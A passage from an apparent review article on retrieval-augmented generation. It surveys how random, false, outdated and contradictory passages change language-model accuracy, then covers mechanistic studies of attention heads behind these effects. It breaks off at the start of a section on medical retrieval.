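Under the revised settings, adding 14 random passages lowered every model's score, but never by more than 2.6 points. Even with the original prompt, three of the four newer models did worse with noise. The exception was Llama-3-8B, whose baseline score of 14.6% with the answer in the prompt suggests that something had gone wrong in that baseline.

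The result still depends on the prompt's wording. With a second revised prompt, which asked for a short answer and allowed "Unsure about answer", adding 14 random passages raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 2.2 points and lowered Llama-2-7B's by 5.0.

Mazuryk and colleagues conclude that 4-bit precision did not cause the original effect. The MPT-7B results support this conclusion, since noise improved that model's accuracy at full precision too. Their full-precision results for Llama-2-7B are inconsistent. Adding 14 random passages left accuracy at about 61% in one comparison but lowered it to 53.6% in another.

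The reproduction team tested the revised settings only with a gold passage in the prompt. They reproduced the 35% gain under the original settings, but did not check whether it holds with a better prompt and a longer limit. The gain seems likely to shrink for the same reasons, though nobody has shown this directly.

### How a 15-token limit can create a benefit

Both studies counted a reply as correct if it contained an accepted answer. One question asked where the surname Mora comes from, and the answer in the gold passage was Spanish. The model began "The answer can be found in Document", added the document's number, and reached the token limit partway through the document's title. The reply was counted as wrong, although the model may well have been about to give the right answer.

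Random passages could raise a model's score by changing how it phrases its replies, even if they make it slightly worse at finding answers. Suppose a model is tested on 100 questions. With only the gold passage, it finds the answer 80 times, but 30 of those replies start with a long preamble and hit the length cap before giving the answer, so it scores 50%. With random passages added, it finds the answer 78 times and only 10 of those replies are cut off before the answer, so it scores 68%.

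Llama-3-8B's strange baseline was an example of this. According to Mazuryk and colleagues, 73.6% of its outputs contained placeholder text, such as a row of underscores followed by "extract max 5 tokens", and 98.5% of those were wrong. The model gained so much from noise mostly because it stopped writing placeholders.

The NO-RES option caused another problem. With a chat template and a 100-token output limit but the original instructions, Llama-2-7B's accuracy still rose from 54.7% to 68.9% when 14 random passages were added. NO-RES appeared in 51.7% of its wrong answers to the gold-only prompts, even though those prompts always contained the answer. The gain disappeared once the researchers removed the NO-RES option and the five-token limit from the prompt. Because they removed both together, the experiment doesn't show which mattered more.

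A tight cap on answer length can also exaggerate harm. With a chat template and the 15-token limit, adding 14 random passages lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 67.5% to 35.2% and raised the share of its errors that were cut-off replies from 46.0% to 73.6%. With a 100-token limit, adding 14 random passages raised accuracy by 3 points. The 15-token results are therefore a poor measure of how well a model ignores noise, whether they show a gain or a loss. The same doubt applies to the 14-point loss from one on-topic passage, which the reproduction confirmed only under the original settings. The previous section's results on hard distracting passages are better evidence that on-topic passages do harm.

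Unrelated text caused larger losses in other recent tests. In *FIDES* (2026), injecting 50% random documents into the retrieved set lowered the accuracy of a standard RAG system using LLaMA3-8B by 12.8 points on PopQA. If the random documents replaced retrieved ones, part of that loss would come from missing answers rather than distraction. *URAG* (2026) avoided this problem by adding ten random documents to ten retrieved ones without removing any. Accuracy held up on ODEX, a task the models already did well, but fell sharply for most RAG methods on two others. A later section describes a drop in accuracy on biomedical questions after researchers added 20 unrelated documents.

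### NoiserBench and "beneficial" noise

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pandora's Box or Aladdin's Lamp*, tested a wider range of bad text. Their benchmark, NoiserBench, has seven types of noise, six of which appear in the retrieved documents. Each multiple-choice question has a correct option, two wrong ones and "Uncertain". The gold passage is in the middle of the retrieved list. The first two columns of results are averages over seven datasets. The last column is an average over eight models on one dataset, RGB, which has 300 questions based on recent news.

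| What is in the prompt | Llama-3-8B (%) | Qwen2-7B (%) | Eight models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No passages | 51.6 | 43.0 | 36.0 |
| Gold passage only | 86.6 | 86.5 | 72.2 |
| Gold + false passages ("counterfactual") | 45.6 | 34.0 | 25.4 |
| Gold + on-topic passages without the answer ("supportive") | 85.4 | 83.7 | 66.2 |
| Gold + spelling errors ("orthographic") | 84.0 | 83.8 | 66.5 |
| Gold + off-topic passages ("semantic") | 88.7 | 86.6 | 62.3 |
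| Gold + web links or code ("datatype") | 86.9 | 88.1 | 78.1 |
| Gold + random words ("illegal sentence") | 89.9 | 88.1 | 79.6 |

False passages did by far the most damage. They lowered Llama-3-8B's score by 41 points and Qwen2-7B's by more than 52, so both models did worse than with no passages at all, even though the prompt included the gold passage. The multiple-choice format may have made the drop larger, because the wrong options were counterfactual answers and often included the false passage's claim.

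Wu and colleagues call off-topic passages, links or code, and random words beneficial. That label doesn't fit off-topic passages in their own tests of eight models, where these passages lowered average accuracy by 9.9 points. Accuracy barely changed for four models but fell by 11 to 28 points for the other four (Llama-2-13B, Mistral-7B, Vicuna-13B and Baichuan2-13B). The researchers suggest that weaker models are easier to mislead.

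Random words raised the eight-model average by 7.4 points, but most of the gain came from Llama-2-13B, which rose from 29.3% to 72.3%. Without that model, the average gain is about 2.3 points.

The criticism of *The Power of Noise* could apply here too. Even with the gold passage in the prompt, Llama-2-13B scored 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The most likely explanation, as with Llama-3-8B in the reproduction, is that the model failed to reply in a usable form. Cut-off replies are a less likely cause, because NoiserBench's sample outputs are several sentences long.

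The researchers themselves proposed that beneficial noise makes answers more standardised. When they compared 100 pairs of outputs per dataset by hand, an average of 26 were better formatted with the noise and 23 without it, a small difference. Statistical tests on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B suggest that the gains from random words were not due to chance, but those tests can't distinguish a formatting effect from a real improvement in reading. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to rerun the experiment with several prompts and templates, as Mazuryk's team did for the earlier study.

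The seventh type of noise is in the question. The researchers wrote 500 questions with false premises, such as which country hosted the 1980 World Cup (no World Cup was held that year), and counted an answer as correct if the model rejected the premise. Averaged over the eight models, accuracy was 79.9% closed-book, 88.5% with accurate background passages and 34.2% with false ones. False passages caused a net loss of 45.7 points from the closed-book result, so they must have turned at least 57% of the correct closed-book answers into wrong ones.

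Even a small share of false passages can lower a model's accuracy. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) found this with GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.1 by varying how much of the context was misleading.

### Outdated passages

Outdated passages are misleading passages that used to be right. No one has to plant them, and they may come from an official source. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collected 317 cases in which official advice or rules had changed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. In one medical example, it was once standard to give beta-blockers routinely after a heart attack to patients whose hearts still pumped normally.

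One study used only questions that a model had answered correctly without any documents, then added one outdated document to the prompt and no others. With neutral wording that gave only the document's year and recommendation, 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's became wrong. Telling the models to follow the document if it conflicted with their prior knowledge raised these rates to 66% and 75%.

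The neutral figures measure harm more fairly, because a model that follows the outdated document in the other condition is following instructions. But many real systems also tell the model to rely on its documents, so the higher rates may be close to those in practice. The samples were small, with 53 answers for Llama and 51 for Qwen.

With the instruction, flip rates across four open models ranged from 17% to 91%, and were highest in medicine and lowest in software. Strong closed-book knowledge gave little protection. GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions correctly without documents, but one outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. When the document was up to date, the open models followed it in 97–100% of trials.

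A date on the document was not enough to stop the models from following outdated advice. For 50 of the changes, Ahmed and colleagues kept the old document fixed and varied only the stated date of the question, setting it before or after the advice changed. The models adjusted their answers only slightly. When the prompt also stated when the old advice had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the current answer in all 50 cases, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 47 or 50, depending on whether the information came as prose or in a table.

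Retrieval often returns old and new versions of a fact together. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) built questions from facts that changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia. In the prompt, they gave the model the current date and each passage's date, and told it to prefer the newest information. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, and every prompt in it contains the gold passage.

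| Model | Gold + 6 distracting | Gold + 1 outdated, most relevant first | Gold + 1 outdated, newest first | Gold + 1 outdated, oldest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 92.6 | 83.0 | 90.1 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.9 | 68.1 | 71.3 | 63.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.9 | 55.6 | 42.1 | 70.0 |

When passages were ordered by relevance, accuracy was 10 to 19 points lower with one outdated passage than with six distracting ones. The outdated passage also led to more wrong answers, as opposed to replies that admitted uncertainty. For Qwen2.5-7B, wrong answers rose from 4.6% to 21.7%. Putting the newest passages first helped both Llama models but badly hurt Qwen2.5-7B, so no single order is safe for all models.

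This test was demanding because the outdated passages were earlier versions of the same article and nearly identical to the gold ones. Ouyang and colleagues point out that old information on the real web is more varied.

Search does little to keep outdated passages out. In a mock search engine, the top five results included an outdated document for 88% of questions and a current one for 87%. Giving newer documents more weight cut the first figure to 50%, but it also cut the second to 70%.

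### Contradictory abstracts

Medical evidence can also conflict without any single passage being clearly false or out of date. In *Contradictions in Context*, Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how this affects answers about medicines. They turned six standard headings from official Australian consumer leaflets for 1,476 medicines into questions, such as "How do I use abacavir?", and used the leaflets for the reference answers. The evidence came from PubMed abstracts published between 1975 and 2025, with up to 20 candidates per question.

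To find contradictions, the researchers paired similar sentences from different abstracts and had a classifier estimate the probability that each pair conflicted. The contradiction score for two abstracts was the highest probability among their sentence pairs. The researchers then told five language models to answer using only five abstracts, which were either the most similar to the question, the most contradictory or the least contradictory.

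The main measure was ROUGE-1, which compares the individual words in an answer with those in the reference. Its usual form is 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference and recall R is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer.

Javadi and colleagues report that the average ROUGE-1 score fell by 18.2% from the most-similar condition to the most-contradictory one, but the average fall calculated from their scores for individual models is only about 12%. The score fell by 4% for Falcon-3-7B and 20% for Mixtral-8x7B.

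Most of even this smaller fall may have little to do with contradiction. Scores with the least-contradictory abstracts were also about 9% below those with the most-similar ones, and going from least to most contradictory lowered the average by only about a further 3.5%. The most-similar set also had the advantage of a ranking formula that gave a weight of 0.3 to a term that was highest for the newest abstracts. The comparison therefore mixes relevance, age and contradiction, and the study never compared old abstracts with new ones directly.

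A word-overlap score is also weak evidence about correctness. If the reference answer were "Do not take this medicine with alcohol", the dangerous reply "Do take this medicine with alcohol" would score 0.92, because all six of its words appear in the reference. The correct reply "Avoid drinking while on these tablets" would score 0. Over thousands of questions, a lower average shows that answers have moved away from the wording of the leaflets, but not how many became wrong. Even the study's best average score was only 0.163, which is unsurprising because the models summarise research abstracts and the references are written for patients. The study also had no closed-book arm, so harmful flips can't be counted from its results.

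### How the harms rank

Comparisons are most reliable within one experiment, where the questions and models are the same. These comparisons clearly show that passages supporting a wrong answer do the most harm. On NoiserBench, false passages lowered the scores of two models by 41 to 53 points, while on-topic passages without the answer lowered them by 1 to 3. In the Wikipedia experiment, one outdated passage did more harm than six distracting ones. No study here tested false and outdated passages on the same questions, so it is unknown whether false ones are worse. The false passages also came with multiple-choice options that suited them, while the outdated ones came with dates and an instruction to prefer the newest.

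Distracting passages do the next most harm, although the hard ones in the previous section did much more than the weak ones. Unrelated passages usually do the least. With a gold passage next to the question and a sensible prompt, 14 unrelated passages lowered current small models' scores by 0 to 3 points in most tests.

The studies disagree most about whether on-topic or random passages do more harm. In *The Power of Noise*, a single on-topic passage hurt Llama-2-7B more than a single random one did. In NoiserBench's eight-model results, off-topic passages did more harm on average than on-topic ones, because four of the models had large losses. NoiserBench put the gold passage in the middle of the list, and Llama-2-7B also did badly with random text when the gold passage was there. The gold passage's position and the choice of model may therefore explain much of the disagreement.

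It is unclear where contradictory passages rank in this order. The one study that isolates them did not measure correctness, and it found only a small effect after accounting for relevance. When two passages disagree because one is false or outdated, the results for false and outdated passages are a better guide to the harm.

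## How does a passage displace an answer the model already knew?

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. Before each one, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token it could write next, and converts the scores into probabilities. A passage makes a correct answer wrong by lowering the scores of the right answer's tokens, raising those of another answer's tokens, or both.

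In an invented example with only two possible answers, the right one has a closed-book logit of 3.0 and the wrong one 1.5. The right answer's probability is

e^3.0 / (e^3.0 + e^1.5) = 20.1 / (20.1 + 4.5) = 82%.

A passage then moves the logits to 2.7 and 3.5, which leaves the right answer with 31%. The table separates the two changes.

| What the passage changes | Right answer's logit | Wrong answer's logit | Probability of the right answer |
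|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (closed-book) | 3.0 | 1.5 | 82% |
| Only the right answer's logit | 2.7 | 1.5 | 77% |
| Only the wrong answer's logit | 3.0 | 3.5 | 38% |
| Both | 2.7 | 3.5 | 31% |

Here the boost to the wrong answer is enough by itself to flip the result. Without that boost, the right answer's logit would have to fall by more than 1.5 to flip it.

Researchers have described four ways a retrieved passage can displace an answer the model already knew. The prompt may instruct the model to use only the passages. The model may treat a passage as evidence against what it learned in training. Words may become more probable simply because they are in the prompt. Irrelevant text may make the model less likely to give the right answer, even if the text offers no alternative. These mechanisms can act together, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

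### An instruction to use only the passages

Many RAG prompts tell the model to answer from the passages alone and to decline if the answer isn't there. A model that follows these instructions will withhold correct answers it already knows whenever the search fails to find them.

Fasolino tested a prompt of this kind on Llama 3.1 8B, compressed to 4-bit precision. For each question, the system retrieved three passages from a pool of about 19,600 sentences of fact-checking evidence and ten passages Fasolino wrote. Each condition had 147 runs.

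| What was in the prompt | Correct (%) | Abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No passages | 83.7 | 0.0 |
| Three retrieved passages, unaltered | 77.6 | 12.2 |
| Three true passages on other subjects | 0.0 | 100.0 |

When asked which team the American football player Colin Kaepernick played for, the model answered "San Francisco 49ers" without retrieved passages and "Not enough information" with them. Fasolino concludes that under this instruction the passages replace the model's knowledge rather than compete with it.

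Fasolino also falsified retrieved passages by swapping names, changing numbers or inserting a "not". The "fooled rate" was the share of answers that were correct with clean passages but not with altered ones. It was 0.4% when no passage had actually changed, 35.7% with one altered passage, 54.0% with two and 72.0% with three. The name is a little misleading because many of the lost answers were abstentions. With three altered passages, the model abstained in 62.9% of all runs and repeated an altered detail in only 15.2%.

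These rates are rough because they come from one small model and 37 distinct questions. The 95% interval for three altered passages runs from 52% to 92%. The number of altered passages also depended on whether the text contained anything to alter, so each group had a different mix of questions. In the group with no altered passages, the model abstained in 31.3% of runs, compared with 12.2% for clean passages overall.

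The closed-book runs used a different instruction because a model can't answer from passages it doesn't have. Fasolino's comparison therefore changes both the instruction and the passages, and no condition gave the model irrelevant passages while allowing it to answer from memory.

In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave five models 100 questions from PopQA, each with a one-sentence document stating a wrong answer, and varied the instruction while keeping the document the same. One prompt told the model to use only the document. The other told it to use its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors.

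| Model | Gave the document's answer, told to use only the document (%) | Same, told to use its own knowledge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100 | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 11.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 100 | 70.8 |

The percentages in the last column appear to leave out replies that gave neither the document's answer nor the model's own. The range over all 100 questions would be 5% to 63%, going by the study's breakdown of the same results.

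This is strong evidence that the instruction caused the effect, because nothing else differed and the effect was very large in recent models. It doesn't separate the effect of the warning about errors from that of the permission to use memory. Instructions also mattered in the previous section's tests of outdated documents, where telling two open models to follow the document roughly doubled the share of correct answers they lost.

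An instruction to use only the passages can also make a model omit true facts that the passages lack, which a later section covers.

### The passage as evidence against memory

Without a strict instruction, the outcome depends partly on how confident the model was and how believable the passage is. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured both in *ClashEval*, using 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places. They replaced the right answer in each passage with values that ranged from slightly wrong to absurd. For doses, the values ranged from 0.1 to 10 times the true figure. The prompt simply told the model to use the retrieved context to answer.

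When the closed-book answer was right and the passage was wrong, GPT-4o adopted the passage's answer 60.8% of the time, gave neither answer 6.5% of the time, and kept its correct answer only about a third of the time. Claude Opus, the most resistant of the six models, adopted the wrong answer 31.3% of the time. These models are now old, but the design is still useful because it starts from correct closed-book answers, which are the only ones a harmful flip can affect.

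Wu and colleagues altered values in passages and found that plausible errors misled models more often than implausible ones. Because they changed the values themselves, the effect of plausibility is causal. In one example, the correct maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation was 30 mg, and GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a passage. It accepted 30 mg from the original passage and 45 mg, which is 50% too high, from an altered one, but kept its answer of 20 mg when the passage gave 3, 12 or 300 mg.

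A model's confidence can be measured as the probability it gives to its closed-book answer. For each 10-percentage-point rise in that probability, the chance of adopting the passage's answer fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject. At that rate, a rise from 50% to 100% would lower the chance by only 5 to 22.5 points. This is only a correlation, and questions that models answer confidently may also differ in other ways that make their answers harder to overturn. A later section covers decoding methods that use these probabilities.

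The wrong passage had less influence when it came with others. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer 58.2% of the time when it saw only that passage, and 38.3% of the time when it also saw four documents chosen by similarity to the question. The extra documents may have supported the right answer, or just made the wrong passage a smaller share of the text.

### Why studies of conflict disagree

Studies differ widely on how often a contradicting passage changes a model's answer. Jeripity Venkata contrasts a 2021 study by Longpre and colleagues, in which models ignored the passage about 47% of the time, with a 2024 study by Xie and colleagues, in which they followed it about 96% of the time. The 2021 study swapped one name in real texts, so the remaining details could still point to the original answer, while the 2024 study used fluent texts written to support the false answer.

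This explanation is plausible, but Jeripity Venkata's experiments did not test it, since they used only short, confident sentences. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2024) provides some support. It gave models real documents that corrected their wrong closed-book answers, and the three main models kept their old answers in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases. An update was more likely to fail if the old answer also appeared in the document. However, the models' original answers in these cases were wrong, and right answers may be harder to dislodge.

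The effect of a false passage also depends on how it is presented. In Jeripity Venkata's main experiment, the models answered 450 PopQA questions with one false sentence in context. In one version, the sentence came before the question. In the other, the model's closed-book answer appeared in the conversation as its earlier reply, and the user then said that a new source contradicted it. The table compares results for facts about subjects with few and many Wikipedia page views.

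| Model | Followed the false sentence, obscure facts (%) | Same, well-known facts (%) | After its own answer, obscure facts (%) | Same, well-known facts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 95.3 | 71.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3 | 98.7 | 94.6 | 71.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7 | 97.3 | 96.0 | 94.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3 | 94.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7 | 72.0 | 84.6 | 53.8 |

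When given only the sentence and the question, most models followed the sentence almost every time, no matter how well known the fact was. When the conversation already included their own answer, most models resisted more, especially on well-known facts. Ordinary RAG is closer to the first setup, because the model usually sees the passages before it writes anything.

The models had answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly closed-book, so these figures are not flip rates. A third version, which put a reminder of the model's answer and then the false sentence in a single message, comes closer to a flip rate. Among questions answered correctly closed-book, GPT-5.5 switched to the false answer 98.2% of the time, Gemini 96.2%, Claude 93.2%, DeepSeek 77.5% and Llama 56.6%.

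Rates this high may be partly due to how the false answer was presented. The user stated it as a plain fact, with no source or surrounding text, so a model could have accepted it as a premise. Most of the questions were also about creative works, such as who directed a film, so the figures may not apply to medicine.

The effects of confidence and plausibility could both arise without the model weighing evidence, if a passage adds a fixed amount to the logit of whatever answer it states. If that amount is 2.0, a plausible wrong dose that starts at 1.5 would reach 3.5 and overtake a right answer at 3.0. An absurd dose that starts at −2.0 would reach only 0, and a right answer that starts at 6.0 would stay ahead of either wrong dose.

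A fixed boost can't be the whole explanation, though. In the test that changed only the instruction, GPT-5.5 almost stopped following the false sentence when told to use its own knowledge.

### Words that become likelier because they are in the prompt

Experiments on smaller models find that a word becomes more probable as the answer when it appears in the context, even if it is irrelevant to the question. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) named this effect "contextual entrainment" in *Llama See, Llama Do*. They put a short text before a question and measured how the logits of the possible next tokens changed. When they put "The capital of Canada is Ottawa" before a question about the colour of a mango's flesh, "Ottawa" became more probable as the answer.

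The effect appeared in all five models tested, GPT-2 XL and four Llama models, and even a single random word became more probable after appearing in the context. Such words usually started at probabilities between 0.001% and 0.1%, and the context could multiply these by 10 to 100. Even a hundredfold rise from 0.1% gives only about 10%, so an unrelated word would rarely become the answer this way. A distracting passage is more dangerous because the wrong answer it mentions, such as another date or dose, is often fairly probable already.

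False statements raised the logits of words they contained more than true statements did. In a question about Greece, for example, "Japan is in Africa" raised the logit of "Africa" more than "Japan is in Asia" raised that of "Asia". Irrelevant and random text also slightly lowered the right answer's logit, except in the one model trained to follow instructions. Related text sometimes helped. Llama-3.1-8B continued "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with words such as "love" and "football", but adding a sentence that said Russian is the main language of Russia made "Spanish" more likely.

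Entrainment does not require a repeated cue, unlike the better-known kind of copying in which a model that has seen the sequence A B writes B when A appears again.

The effect varies with model size, and the direction depends on the text. *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models from an older family, Cerebras-GPT, ranging from 111 million to 13 billion parameters. The boost that a false statement gave to its wrong answer fell from 9.69 logits in the smallest model to 2.30 in the largest, while the boost from a random word rose from 0.82 to 1.97. Pythia, another older family, showed the same trends. These are correlations with size, measured on single tokens, and the study did not look for the parts of the model responsible.

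Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, extended the measurement to whole sentences and 26 models from seven families. They found a different trend for false statements. The boost from these rose slightly with model size, while the boost from true statements fell. The two studies measure different things, so they don't settle how model size affects the copying of false claims.

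Liu and Chu also let six models write their own answers. A typical question was which country Tokyo is in. The text before it was either a true sentence about another city, such as "Paris is part of France", or a false one about Tokyo.

| Model | No context, accuracy (%) | True sentence on another subject (%) | False sentence on the same subject (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 79.4 | 44.7 | 22.4 |
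| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 79.2 | 73.0 | 55.3 |
| Mistral-7B, base | 67.4 | 54.4 | 38.1 |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 80.8 | 81.4 | 64.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base | 57.0 | 7.6 | 29.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | 80.8 | 74.3 | 69.0 |

For the instruction-tuned Llama, the false sentence caused a net loss of 23.9 points, so it must have flipped at least 30% of the correct closed-book answers. Base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, lost much more. Some of that loss may come from the format of their replies, as with the noise experiments in the previous section. The base Gemma did worse after a true sentence than after a false one, which is hard to explain by copying alone.

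### Attention heads that copy

To test what causes the boost, researchers have switched off some of the model's attention heads, of which each layer has several. Before the model writes a token, each head gives the earlier tokens weights that add up to 1, then passes on a mixture of information from them in those proportions. The outputs of all the heads feed into the final logits. Setting a head's output to zero removes its contribution without retraining the model.

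Niu and colleagues searched for the attention heads that contribute to entrainment and found that they make up 3–10% of all heads, depending on the kind of fact. Turning these heads off sharply reduced entrainment and brought the model's output close to what it would have been without the distracting text.

Later work suggests that many of these heads are shared across kinds of fact. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, tested 19 kinds, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B, with prompts such as "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". They measured the margin, which is the logit of the right answer (Beijing) minus that of the distractor (Tokyo). They kept only prompts where the model favoured the right answer without the distracting sentence and where adding that sentence lowered the margin by at least 0.5. The margin fell by 3.86 on average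 in these prompts, and a drop of that size divides the odds of the right answer against the distractor by about 47.

Switching off one shared set of 80 heads recovered 146% of the lost margin on average, more than undoing the distractor's effect. Switching off random sets of heads recovered almost nothing. The margin combines a boost to "Tokyo" with any loss for "Beijing", so this result doesn't show which of the two the heads caused. Every answer was a single token in a fixed template, and the study didn't test retrieved passages.

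Liu and Chu found that switching off the copying heads, 2–4% of all heads, nearly halved the average sentence-level boost, from 2.02 to 1.11, while switching off the same number of random heads left it at 2.01. But this had a smaller effect on the answers the model wrote. In the same test, adding a true sentence on another subject lowered average accuracy from 77.5% to 60.7%, and switching off the copying heads raised it to 64.5%, recovering less than a quarter of the loss.

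Disabling larger sets of heads, chosen separately for each kind of fact, removed nearly all of the boost but raised accuracy by only 1.4 points. It lowered accuracy by 6.8 points without distracting text, so damage to ordinary recall may have hidden some of the benefit. Still, copying seems to explain only part of the loss.

### The right answer loses support

Copying can lower the right answer's probability by raising a competitor's logit, but it doesn't explain why the right answer's own logit falls. *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) studies that fall in five base models, four with about 7 to 8 billion parameters and the older GPT-2 XL. In its running example, adding "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" lowered the logit of "Berlin" by 1.1, although the added sentence names no competing city.

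They looked for heads that attend to the irrelevant text and contribute less to the right answer when that text is present. For each prompt, they multiplied a head's attention to the text by the fall in its direct contribution to the right answer's logit, counting any rise as zero. A head's intrusion score is the average of these products across prompts. They call the heads with the highest scores "intrusion heads".

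A high score shows only that attention and lost support occur together. To test whether the heads help cause the lost support, Kukreja and colleagues ran each question with and without the irrelevant text. They then kept the text in the prompt but replaced the top 20 heads' outputs, at the last position before the answer, with the same heads' outputs from the run without the text. If those heads helped cause the lost support, the right answer's logit should recover. As controls, they did the same with 20 random heads, or with 20 heads that had similar intrusion scores.

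| Model | Irrelevant text | Lost logit recovered, intrusion heads (%) | Random heads (%) | Heads with similar scores (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Short | 24.2 | 1.9 | 7.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Long | 22.5 | −0.1 | 6.0 |
| Mistral-7B | Short | 17.9 | 3.6 | 10.8 |
| Mistral-7B | Long | 22.6 | 3.7 | 8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Long | 73.6 | −5.8 | 12.5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Short | 57.8 | 2.9 | 23.0 |
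| Pythia-6.9B | Long | 31.7 | 2.1 | 14.3 |
| GPT-2 XL | Short | 93.0 | 4.7 | 40.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | Long | 32.1 | 2.2 | 13.5 |

The table omits Qwen with short text because that text raised the right answer's logit, so there was no loss to recover. In every case shown, the intrusion heads recovered more than either control, which is good evidence that they cause part of the loss. In Llama, short irrelevant text lowered the right answer's logit by 1.45 on average, so the recovery came to about 0.35. Most of the loss in Llama and Mistral remained.

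The irrelevant text seemed to lower the right answer's score indirectly. When the researchers split each head's output by source, the part from the irrelevant text mostly raised the scores of words related to that text and hardly changed the right answer's score. The right answer's score fell because the rest of the prompt, including the question, contributed less to it. This split measures contributions without intervening on them, so it is weaker evidence than the restoration test.

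A head that attends to irrelevant text must attend less to something else. In Llama, most of that attention came from the marker at the start of the prompt rather than from the question's words, so attention diverted from the question doesn't fully explain the weakening either.

### Does blocking these heads restore correct answers?

The restoration test needs a clean run for comparison, which a system in use doesn't have. Kukreja and colleagues therefore also blocked about ten intrusion heads in each model from attending to the context and changed nothing else. They didn't block heads that are important for reading useful passages. Blocking the intrusion heads recovered an average of 57% of the accuracy lost to irrelevant text on two sets of maths problems and two question-answering sets.

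One of the sets was PubMedQA, which consists of biomedical questions about research abstracts. The prompt contained the supporting abstract and up to four irrelevant ones. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Supporting abstract only | + 2 irrelevant | Same, heads blocked | + 4 irrelevant | Same, heads blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82 | 54 | 58 | 60 | 67 |
| Mistral-7B | 86 | 58 | 58 | 58 | 79 |
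| Qwen2.5-7B | 74 | 48 | 48 | 44 | 70 |

Blocking the heads helped a lot with four irrelevant abstracts but did almost nothing with two, even though two had reduced accuracy about as much. The paper doesn't explain this difference. The average recovery on PubMedQA is 63.3% in the main results but 45.3% in an appendix that includes only the comparisons where every intervention was tested. Adding a single irrelevant abstract had slightly helped Pythia, and blocking the heads in that case lowered accuracy by nine points.

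The effect on simple factual prompts was tiny. In Llama, blocking the ten heads raised the right answer's logit by 0.009 with short irrelevant text and 0.015 with long. But with eight extra passages in the prompt, the same intervention restored 29 points on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining two passages. Changes in the logit of a single fact therefore can't account for the whole benefit on longer tasks.

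Intrusion heads may be different from the heads that copy words. In Llama-3.1-8B, 17 of the top 20 intrusion heads were in the last third of the model's layers, compared with 3 of the 36 copying heads that Niu and colleagues had found for questions about capitals. The two sets also had no heads in common, but this is weaker evidence, because two unrelated sets of those sizes would share only 0.7 heads on average.

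### Finding the route in a working system

The best causal evidence for the instruction route comes from large recent models, while the evidence about attention heads comes mostly from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Much of that attention-head research also scores only the next token or a one-word answer. The PubMedQA results are closer to real use, but like the earlier gold-passage tests, they do not measure cases where a passage turns a correct answer into a wrong one.

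None of these studies traced why individual correct answers turned wrong in a working medical system. The published answer to the Advil question doesn't show whether GPT-4o repeated 400 mg because its prompt told it to rely on the passages, because several trials seemed to support that dose, or because the figure appeared so often.

A developer could narrow down the cause by changing one thing at a time. If the correct dose returns when the prompt allows the model to use its own knowledge, the instruction was at least part of the cause. If it returns when the passages say "a single dose" instead of "400 mg", the cause involved the stated figure, though this wouldn't distinguish copying from weighing. If the answer stays wrong with unrelated passages of the same length, lost support becomes a more likely explanation. Each version would need several runs to allow for chance.

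These tests work best for short answers. When a model writes out its reasoning first, a false cue can affect an intermediate step. A later section covers that case and how reasoning models attend to distractors.

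## When does retrieval lower accuracy on medical questions, and when does it raise it?

Retrieval nearly tripled a model's share of correct answers in one medical test but lowered a much stronger model's share by five percentage points in another. The tests differed in how well the model could answer without retrieval and in whether the documents contained the answers. These two differences explain much of the disagreement between medical studies of retrieval.

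### From search to answer

Kim and colleagues followed information through a standard medical RAG system to see where it was lost or corrupted. They took 100 questions from real patients and 100 in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B answered each one with and without retrieval, giving 800 responses. Nine medical students and nine residents or clinical fellows then made 80,482 judgements about the passages, citations and responses. Those rating the responses did not know which model had written them or whether it had used retrieval.

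The judgements were based on "must-have statements", single facts that an adequate answer needs. For the Advil question, one might be that a first dose is 200 mg. Clinicians had already labelled these facts for the patient questions. For the exam questions, GPT-4o picked them out of expert explanations, and a medical student who checked 293 statements agreed with 80.9% of its choices. The 200 questions had 1,924 statements in total, an average of nearly ten each.

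A passage counted as relevant if it supported at least one of these statements, fully or in part.

| | Patient questions | Exam-style questions | All |
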